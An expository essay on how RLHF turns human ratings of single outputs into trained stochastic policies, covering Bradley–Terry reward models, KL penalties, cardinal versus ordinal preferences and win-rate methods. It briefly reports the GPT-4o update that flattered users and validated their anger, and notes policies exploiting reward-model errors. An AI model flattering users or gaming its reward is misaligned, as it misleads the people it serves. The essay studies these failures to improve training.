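# Human Ratings of Single Outputs and the Training of Stochastic Policies

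## How ratings of single outputs train a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. In its basic form, a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. Developers train a second model on thousands of these choices to predict what people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the original system. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one part of how companies train their leading language models.

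Each of these judgments concerns one output or one pair, but training produces a system that can answer the same question in many ways, some common and some very rare. A person could approve every answer they saw and still reject the system after learning how often it gives each kind of answer. How well judgments of single outputs can support a choice between whole systems depends on what the judgments contain and how the training procedure uses them.

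### Policies and episodes

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy, the rule by which a system acts, as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt x, the action is the output y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π produces y given x. Such a policy is stochastic, so a user who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

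The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random and appends it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. All possible answers, with their probabilities, make up the output distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of exactly 100 tokens, and each has some probability, however small, unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens.

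An episode is one complete run of a policy. For a chatbot that answers a single question, Lambert counts one prompt plus one completion as the whole episode. An agent that repairs software may issue hundreds of commands, and its episode includes all of them and the computer's responses. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action and notes that a conversation of several turns can easily exceed 10,000 tokens. A sample is one episode drawn at random.

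Three sources of chance decide which episode occurs, and Lambert's formula for its probability multiplies them together:

P(episode) = P(starting situation) × P(the policy's choices) × P(the environment's responses)

The probability of an episode is the product of three factors: the probability of the prompt, the probability that the policy samples a given output, and the probability of the environment's response. The developer has little control over which prompt arrives. The environment's response might be that a web page loads or fails to load, or that a user follows or ignores advice. In an episode with many steps, the policy and the environment alternate, so the last two factors are each a product of many probabilities. If an agent deletes a file, the policy's sampled output explains the deletion, but the policy does not determine whether someone had kept a backup. In the standard set-up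 for chatbots, the episode ends with the answer, so the environment's factor drops out.

### From a choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present shape. The goal was for simulated robots and Atari-playing programs to learn tasks without access to the score. Contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say the two couldn't be compared, which kept the pair out of the dataset. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip.

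The raters judged clips of one to two seconds taken from longer runs, not whole episodes. With language models, the rater usually compares two complete answers to the same prompt, or two possible next replies in a conversation.

Asking people to score every run would cost far too much, so their choices train a stand-in. This reward model gives each output a numerical score, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

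P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores predict that people will choose each output half the time. A lead of 1 point predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, a lead of 2 predicts 88%, and a lead of 5 predicts more than 99%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

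Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons. A choice that the model gave a probability of 88% adds only 0.13 to that sum, while one it gave 12% adds 2.1, so poorly predicted choices influence the fit more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better.

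Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 points to every score would not change the predictions. Zero therefore has no meaning on this scale, and no particular score marks an output as good enough. The size of a gap reflects how reliably people choose one output over the other, not how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) bases its case against comparison data on this loss of information about severity.

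### From scores to a policy

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent to maximize the predicted reward, with no penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) carried the procedure over to language models. Its labelers picked the best of four outputs, which spread the cost of reading the prompt, and its objective included a penalty for drifting from the model as it stood before preference training. That earlier model is the reference policy, π₀. In what has become the standard form, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

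E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

where the prompts x come from a training set and the outputs y from the policy itself.

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs, with each output weighted by its probability under the policy. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over outputs drawn from the new policy, so it is large when the new policy concentrates on outputs that were rare under the reference. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference and limits how much it can change to raise the average score.

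The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that without it the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. This does happen in practice. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models trained without the penalty often produce nonsensical text. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a reason that would apply even if the reward model were perfect. If one output has the highest score, any probability on the others lowers the average, so the best policy under the first term alone gives that output every time, and a model trained to write stories would always write the same one.

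Korbak and colleagues also show exactly which policy maximizes the full objective:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The formula covers every possible output, including those no one has read. If β is 0.5 and one output scores a point higher than another, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. An output with a very low score becomes much rarer, but its probability does not reach zero.

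Real training only approaches that ideal policy. The policy produces some answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high scorers more likely, so the result depends heavily on which answers the policy happens to produce. Clay and colleagues gave models an all-or-nothing reward for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already gave the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to give it reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Because the two models also differed in size, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rate, but the team also changed that rate directly. Models that they had first taught the quotation learned quickly, and models in which they had suppressed it to nearly 0% failed.

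A sufficiently dense and accurate reward that gives credit for partial success can overcome this obstacle. Under an all-or-nothing reward, though, an output that the policy never samples receives no reward or penalty, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates based on other outputs.

### What has changed since 2017

Human choices now supply only part of the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer sources. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria. A language model grades the answer on each criterion separately, and a program combines the grades into one number. Rubrics seem to help. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites relative gains of up to 31% over training on simple rating scales, measured on HealthBench, a test of health-related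 answers. It also warns that a badly written rubric can give an unsupported claim a higher reward than an honest one.

AI systems also do some of the comparing. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train later versions. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models still comes from people.

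These changes make feedback cheaper and, where outputs can actually be checked, more accurate. The feedback still mostly applies to single outputs. A solution checker or a rubric grader scores an output much as the reward model does.

### Where the gap lies

According to Lambert, the comparison data for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for chatbots, covered about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, labelers saw a few samples from the astronomical number of outputs the model could produce. Their comparisons were the only human contribution to the reward, and the optimizer used the resulting scores to shift probability across the model's entire output distribution.

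For a given prompt x, the average score in the objective is the sum of π(y | x) × r(x, y) over all possible outputs y. Human judgment enters through the scores r, and the probabilities come from the policy. No one at any step looks at the probabilities and the scores together and decides whether they want that combination.

This would be harmless if each score equaled the output's true worth, on one scale for all prompts, and people cared only about the average. The sum would then rank policies correctly, and nobody would have to inspect a distribution. The reward model is meant to judge outputs that no person has seen, but its scores for them are extrapolations, and Casper and colleagues observe that training tends to push the policy toward the regions where the reward model is inaccurate. A rater who sees a few draws will also usually miss a harm that occurs once in a thousand.

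### Good, better and acceptable

Three questions are easy to run together here. Is this output good? Is this policy better than that one? Is this policy acceptable?

Choosing one output over another does not establish that the chosen output is good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. Whether one policy is better than another depends on how often each policy produces each output, so Whitfill and Slocum distinguish preferences over models from preferences over responses. Judging whether a policy is acceptable requires a standard outside the comparison, because even the better of two policies may be unfit for release, and even the worse may be fine.

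OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it on April 28.

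One reading is that the new policy did better in the comparison but still fell short of the standard. OpenAI's own account partly blames the tests, which lacked the right signals to detect the problem, so the policy may never have been better. In either case, a favorable comparison with users did not show that the model was fit to release.

In an artificial example, two policies answer the same prompt every time, and the episode ends with the answer, so the policy's own draw is the only source of chance. The steady policy always gives an answer worth 0. The gambling policy gives an answer worth +1 with probability 0.999 and a disaster worth −5,000 with probability 0.001. These numbers are what the answers are really worth to the people affected, which may differ from the scores a rater or a reward model would give. Each policy is then a lottery in the decision theorist's sense, a set of outcomes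 with stated probabilities. The expected value of the steady policy is 0, and that of the gambling policy is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−5,000), or about −4.0.

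## What a rating must contain for policies to be ranked correctly

Ranking the steady policy (0) above the gambling policy (−4.0) assumes that a single number can express what each answer is worth and that people should compare policies by the average of those numbers. Neither assumption is obvious, but both follow from four conditions on a person's preferences between policies. If these conditions hold, people can rank policies from ratings of single outputs, without inspecting a whole policy, as long as the ratings include how much better one output is than another. Most preference data lacks this information because it records only which output is better.

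### Four conditions and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the original result for lotteries in the 1940s. Whitfill and Slocum adapt a later version to language models, where a policy assigns each prompt a lottery over outputs. They interpret the preferences as the developer's.

The first condition is completeness, which means that for any two policies, the developer either prefers one or is indifferent. A developer has incomplete preferences if they cannot say whether a blunt, accurate chatbot is better than a kind, vague one, but would not call them equal either. The second condition is transitivity, which means that a developer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without it, a developer could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking would exist.

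Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. With the values in the example, the steady answer is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 in 5,001 chance of disaster and a good answer otherwise. A developer who would turn down the gamble however small the chance of disaster violates continuity.

The last condition, independence, says that if policy A is better than policy B, mixing each with the same third policy in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. Suppose a company already sends a random 30% of its traffic to an old chatbot and has to choose a new one for the rest. Under independence, the better choice for the other 70% doesn't depend on what the old chatbot is like. This condition can fail when variety across outputs is desired.

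Whitfill and Slocum's first theorem is that a developer's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some score r(x, y) exists such that the developer ranks policies by

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The standard argument for a single prompt compares every output with the best and worst possible outputs. By continuity, each output y is exactly as good as some gamble that gives the best output with probability u(y) and the worst otherwise. By independence, replacing every output with its equivalent gamble leaves the policy exactly as good as before. The policy is then a gamble between the best and worst outputs, and its chance of giving the best is the average of u(y), weighted by how often the policy produces each y. Of two policies, the one with the higher chance is better, so u can serve as the score.

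On this scale, the good answer scores 1, the disaster 0, and the steady answer 5,000/5,001, or about 0.9998. The gambling policy averages 0.999, so it still ranks below the steady answer.

To cover many prompts, Whitfill and Slocum treat each prompt as decision theorists treat a possible state of the world. A policy has a lottery for each prompt, just as an investment plan has a payoff for each state of the economy. The same output can have different values for different prompts, which is necessary because "yes" is the right answer to some questions and a terrible one to others. The sum has no separate term for how often users send each prompt, so the score must also reflect that frequency, unless the mix of prompts in the training set matches real use.

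Their second theorem settles how much of the scale is arbitrary. Two scores rank all policies identically exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

where a is one positive number for all prompts and b(x) can be any number for each prompt. The constants b(x) are harmless because a policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to one, so every policy gains the same amount. For ranking policies, then, it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero. The factor a is different, because it has to be the same everywhere. Doubling the scores on proofreading prompts alone would make a mistake there count for twice as much against a mistake in medical advice.

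People who rate single outputs without seeing their probabilities can still provide all that is needed from them to rank policies correctly, because the probabilities come from the policies. But their ratings must measure how much better one output is than another, using the same scale for all prompts.

### Why the order of outputs is not enough

Ordinal judgments establish which output is better, and cardinal judgments also establish by how much. In the example, the good answer ranks above the steady answer, and the steady answer ranks above the disaster, whether the disaster is worth −5 or −5,000. At −5, the gambling policy averages 0.999 − 0.005 = +0.994 and wins, but it loses if the disaster is worth less than the break-even value of −999. Someone who knows only the order therefore can't tell which policy is better.

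In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how general this problem is. For each kind of data, they ask which reward functions would produce identical data, however much was collected. The data is good enough for a purpose if all those reward functions lead to the same result. The agents they study act over many steps, and the value of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

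Noiseless comparisons, in which the rater always picks the more valuable stretch of behavior, can leave the rewards largely undetermined. In every environment, multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the comparisons unchanged, which is harmless. In some environments, the comparisons also stay the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Most of the other kinds of data studied are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback, but noiseless comparisons are not, because order alone is insufficient when outcomes depend on chance. A developer could in principle recover the relative sizes of the differences in value between episodes by asking people to choose between lotteries over episodes, since those choices determine the episodes' values up to a shared positive factor and constant.

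Whitfill and Slocum's main result does without chance altogether. They prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always return the best available policy, however many comparisons it gets. The proof needs two policies and two imaginary developers:

1. The policies give identical answers to every prompt but two. On a question about a drug dose, policy A gives the better answer. On a request to proofread a birthday card, policy B does.
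2. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt. The first cares more about the dose and prefers A overall. The second cares more about the card and prefers B.
3. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the two developers make the same choices, and their datasets are identical.
4. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must therefore return the same policy for both developers, and for one of them it is the wrong policy.

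The data don't rule out the second developer's priorities, odd as they may be. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other improves the style of two answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that ordinal methods will choose the best policy, but it doesn't show that they usually choose badly. If one policy is at least as good as another on every prompt, the order of the answers is enough to rank the two policies. How much the missing guarantee matters depends on how often training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate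 reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it began. A higher loss means that the policy has moved toward the rejected answer relative to the preferred one. This doesn't necessarily mean that users get a worse answer, but it suggests that training makes trade-offs that no rater has weighed.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue instead that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, since any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves the best output in first place. This is correct for a system that can always give the best output for every prompt. Such a system would never have to choose between the steady policy and the gambling policy, because it could give the good answer every time.

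Real training is more constrained. The penalty for departing from the reference policy limits how far probabilities can move, and a network of fixed size can't improve every answer at once. The penalty also makes the result depend on the size of the gaps between ratings, as well as their order. With the penalty's weight β at 0.5, widening a gap from one point to two leaves the order unchanged, but training multiplies the odds of the higher-rated output over the lower-rated one by 55 instead of 7.4. When an agent acts in the world, some of the randomness comes from the environment, and no policy can remove it.

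### What a Bradley–Terry gap measures

Both negative results assume that raters choose without noise. Noise can help, because if raters make more mistakes when two outputs are close in value, their error rate shows how close the outputs are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, comparisons with noise of exactly the Bradley–Terry form determine the reward function almost completely, whereas noiseless comparisons do not. They add that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

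Defending ordinary comparison data therefore requires assuming that raters choose more consistently when the difference in value between two answers is larger. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters will choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same size, even though the second matters far more.

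The steady and gambling policies show what this does to a ranking. A Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that raters choose the good answer over the steady one 73% of the time, a gap of 1, and choose the steady answer over the disaster 99.9% of the time, a gap of about 7. With the steady answer at 0, the gambling policy's average fitted score is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−7) = 0.999 − 0.007 = +0.992

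The fitted scores now favor the gambling policy, although its true average is −4.0. This happens even though no rater chose wrongly out of ignorance and the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. For the scores to favor the steady policy, the disaster would have to score below −999, which under the formula means raters would choose it about once in 10⁴³⁴ comparisons. No dataset could establish such a rate, and a single accidental click would contradict it.

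If raters never choose the disaster, the formula fits only when the gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the ideal policy then gives the losing output zero probability, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. That would be welcome for the disaster, but the same thing happens to a spelling error that raters never choose. It can also happen by chance, because an output that would win 80% of the time may win every one of a handful of comparisons. In practice, reward models underfit such data and developers regularize them, so the gaps stay finite, but their size then depends partly on training settings unrelated to harm.

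Developers also usually lack a choice frequency. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 for each model. But in a typical preference dataset, each output appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate the size of the gap between two outputs from choices about other, similar pairs.

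Sun and colleagues prove that these estimates converge on the true scores, up to a constant, if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold and the data is plentiful. But their bound on the error in the estimated gap between two scores includes the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better output. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 1,000 when p is 99.9%, so the estimates are least reliable for comparisons that involve a disaster. They advise comparing outputs that are fairly close in value.

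Pooling comparisons from many people creates a further problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. One user's repeated choices would then reveal that user's values, but pooled choices from different users do not reveal the average of their values.

For example, let each user's values run from 0 to 1, and suppose that when two outputs differ by 1, users choose the one they value more 99.3% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of users value output A above output B by 1, while the other 90% value B above A by 0.08. On average A is better, by 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.028. The first group chooses A almost every time, but that rate can't exceed 100%, so the strength of its preference has little effect on the total. The second group chooses A about 40% of the time. Overall A wins 46% of comparisons, so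 a single reward model fitted to them ranks B higher.

At this level of consistency, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound implies that when each user makes one comparison, every training method has some population on which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value. This is the worst case, and it doesn't predict how a method would do on any real population.

### Asking raters how much

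If choices don't show how much better one answer is than another, a developer can ask labelers directly. Researchers have tended to avoid this because people find numerical ratings hard to give and use them inconsistently. A five-point scale doesn't solve the problem either, because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1. Whitfill and Slocum had labelers choose the better of two answers to a prompt and state their willingness to pay, the most they would be happy to pay to get that answer instead of the worse one. Some labelers instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement set at 1.

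Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgments. The labelers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per comparison. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to put all labelers on a common scale. They then trained models to minimize the squared error between the difference in two scores and the stated amount. They prove that this procedure finds the best available policy if the data covers every prompt and output and the amounts are accurate.

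The amounts look sensible in the two printed examples. In one, the prompt asks about common data structures and the rejected answer is just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeler valued the improvement at 6.34. In the other, both answers explain "nuclear family" accurately, but the better one is more formal and informative, and the value is 0.13.

On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained by DPO on the choices alone. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had trained on amounts, but the result does show that the amounts are more than noise. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and count this against Bradley–Terry. That evidence seems weak, because the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in choices about a given pair and doesn't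 constrain how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

The most direct test compared whole policies. The policies in each pair differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could look at all the differences and choose a policy. Each training method then favored one of the two policies based on ratings of the separate answers. The method trained on amounts favored the policy the labeler preferred, or one the labeler liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

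The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Counting ties as correct for both, the cardinal method was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, so the whole advantage comes from a net 28 cases. Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about the size of the effect.

The second experiment used simulated raters. Scores from an existing reward model served as the true values, and the team trained two versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model. One version learned from the exact gap in value between each pair of answers, and the other learned only from which answer was better. The first version's average score was 50% higher, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. Its advantage was concentrated on pairs with large gaps.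 Since the simulated gaps contained no human error, this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than to an estimate of it.

With real labels, the gains shrank:

| Measure | DPO (choices only) | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
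| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. The cardinal version is no better than DPO at picking winners overall, but it does better where more is at stake and worse on style. Both models score poorly in absolute terms, though. A coin flip would score 50% on the first row, and both lose more than 94% of their contests on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers. The results also depend heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty. At 0.01 the cardinal version ranks the better answer higher 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fall to 34%. These results are evidence that strength of preference is worth collecting, but weak evidence about how much it would improve a leading model.

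The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly, but a deeper worry is that what a freelancer would pay to replace a dangerous answer to a stranger's question may have little to do with the harm to the stranger. On a separate set of shared examples, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. A distribution with thin tails is also unlikely to include a harm thousands of times larger than an ordinary improvement, as the disaster in the example would require.

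### Grades, response times and ranks

Many companies already ask raters which answer is better and roughly how much better, with grades such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and use these grades in training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have mostly turned the grades into numbers chosen by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the better answer's score to lead by an extra 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 project instead multiplied the loss by up to 3, depending on the grade.

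Afsharrad and colleagues learn the cut-off points from the data. Their model divides the range of possible score gaps into one interval per grade, and adjusts the cut-off points and the scores together to maximize the probability of the raters' grades. On held-out comparisons, it predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

Grades are an improvement because they can separate the spelling error from the dangerous advice. They still put bad advice and a catastrophe together, because the top grade, "significantly better", has no upper limit and covers both comparisons. Applying Llama 2's margin of 3 to the catastrophe, with the other scores unchanged, lowers its fitted score from −7 to −10. The gambling policy then averages +0.989 and still wins.

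Another approach infers the strength of a preference from response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, starting from the same dilemma of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Because some people read faster than others, the method ranks each person's comparisons only against each other, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the quicker choices. In tests with simulated response times, it matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. However, speed, like consistency, may reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. For example, a pharmacist may need a minute to notice a wrong dose but only a second to spot a less important spelling error.

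The theory behind the method is more promising than the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of the gaps between values is enough to recover the values up to a linear transformation. A rater who says which of two improvements matters more therefore provides cardinal information without giving a number. If the two improvements concern different prompts, the answer bears directly on the trade-off in Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

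*GOPO* (2026) instead responds to the same mismatch by training the policy only on the ranks of the reward model's scores. It treats the magnitudes of those scores as untrustworthy because reward models learn from ordinal data. This avoids relying on differences in quality that nobody measured, but it doesn't recover them. An answer with a typo and a disastrous answer get the same rank if each is the worst answer to its prompt.

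The algorithm it modifies, GRPO, has a related weakness. GRPO draws several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless because it shifts all the scores for that prompt equally. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale, which Whitfill and Slocum's second theorem does not allow. Two answers that differ by 0.1 on one prompt get the same pair of standardized scores as two that differ by 100 on another, so even perfectly cardinal ratings would lose their scale across prompts before the policy is trained on them.

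## Comparing one sample from each policy

Developers often rank policies without asking how much better one answer is than another. They draw one answer from each of two policies, ask a rater to choose, repeat this over many prompts and count. The fraction of comparisons that a policy wins is its win rate. For a single prompt x, the win rate of policy π against policy π′ is

Σ π(y | x) · π′(y′ | x) · P(y beats y′)

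summed over every pair of outputs y and y′.

With a noiseless rater, the gambling policy beats the steady policy in 99.9% of comparisons, because it gives the good answer 999 times in 1,000 and that answer always beats the steady one. Yet the gambling policy's expected value is −4.0, compared with 0 for the steady policy. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the win rate more precise. Making the disaster a thousand times worse wouldn't change the win rate, because every loss counts the same however bad the losing answer is.

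### A good bet that usually loses

Win rates can hide a rare benefit as well as a rare harm. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give an example with two actions. One action always pays 1. The other pays D with probability 1/D, and otherwise pays 1 − ε, slightly less than 1. The expected value of the risky action is

(1/D) · D + (1 − 1/D) · (1 − ε) = 1 + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε)

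which is always more than 1. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is 1.81. But a rater who sees one outcome of each action will choose the risky one only when it pays 10, which happens 10% of the time.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that wins more than half of its comparisons against every rival. Zhang and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns only from comparisons can find the best policy only if that policy is the Condorcet winner. In their example, the Condorcet winner is the sure payment, which is the wrong action, so more data makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong action.

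Their remedy is to show the rater a batch of M episodes for each action and ask which batch has the higher average value. With the numbers above and batches of up to 90, the risky action wins whenever its batch contains at least one payment of 10. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9ᴹ:

| Episodes in each batch | Chance that the risky, better action wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
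| 20 | 88% |

The risky action becomes likely to win the comparison at a batch size of 7. This fits a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, which used a slightly larger version of the problem with D = 10 and a simulated rater who always identified the higher average. Their algorithm settled on the worse policy with batches of 2 and 4, and found the best one with large batches. As the batches grew, the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose, because a larger batch makes each choice more reliable but also uses more episodes.

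They also prove that, in general, the best action is the Condorcet winner if the batch size is at least some constant times D²/Δ², where payoffs lie between 0 and D, and Δ is the smallest gap in expected value between the best action and any other. A wide range of payoffs makes the averages noisier, and a small gap makes them harder to tell apart. In the example, D²/Δ² is 100/0.81², or about 150. A batch of 7 is enough there, but the guarantee has to hold for every problem with the same range and gap.

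### Batches for a one-in-a-million harm

The steady policy wins most comparisons with the gambling policy only if a batch from the gambling policy is more likely than not to include a disaster. At a rate of one disaster per 1,000 answers, the batch must contain at least 693 answers.

Suppose the disaster happens once in a million answers and is worth −5 million, so the gambling policy's expected value is still about −4.0. The batch must then contain about 693,000 answers for the steady policy to win half the time, and about 3 million for it to win 95% of the time. At a minute per answer, one person working full time would need nearly six years to read 693,000 answers and make a single choice. D²/Δ² is about 1.6 trillion, far more than necessary, because it takes into account the range of payoffs but not how rarely the extremes occur.

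The theory also assumes that the rater can average the batch. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches should not be essentially harder than judging single episodes, as long as the batches are not "unbearably large". They note that people who evaluate language models look at several responses from each model, and that people who evaluate drones can watch several flights and judge the success rate or the stability.

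This could go wrong in the drone example, because a success rate counts a crash into a crowd and a missed landing as one failure each. A rater who uses it is counting wins again. To average correctly in the one-in-a-million case, the rater would have to see one disaster among 692,999 good answers and recognize that it outweighs all of them. Comparing batches therefore still requires cardinal judgments, which are judgments of how much better or worse one outcome is than another. The rater makes them mentally and records only which batch won.

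### Maximizing the win rate on purpose

Some researchers nevertheless argue that training should aim at win rates directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

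For each policy π, the inner part finds the rival π′ that does best against it, and the outer part chooses the policy whose best rival does least well. This is a game in which two players each choose a policy, and π* is its Nash equilibrium. When both players choose π*, neither can gain by switching, so no policy beats π* more than half the time.

In practice, the current policy gives one answer and a blend of the current and initial policies gives another. The reward for the update is the preference model's probability that a person would choose the first answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes a simpler method, in which the policy competes against itself, and finds that it may be unstable. The paper adds a stabilizing step and proves that the new method converges with high probability.

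One argument for Nash learning is that preferences can be intransitive and form cycles. A reward model gives each output one score, so it can't represent a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a decisive disadvantage of the usual models, which assume that cycles don't occur.

Cycles between policies can arise even if the rater is perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies, each of which produces one of three numbers with equal probability, and a rater who always prefers the higher number:

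- Policy A gives 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B gives 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C gives 3, 5 or 7.

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of the 9 possible pairings. This cycle comes entirely from comparing single draws, since all three policies have an average of 5 and would tie if ranked by expected value.

Pooling people's choices can also create a cycle. Suppose the numbers are now three people's ratings of three answers. The first person rates answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 3, the second at 4, 6 and 5, and the third at 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

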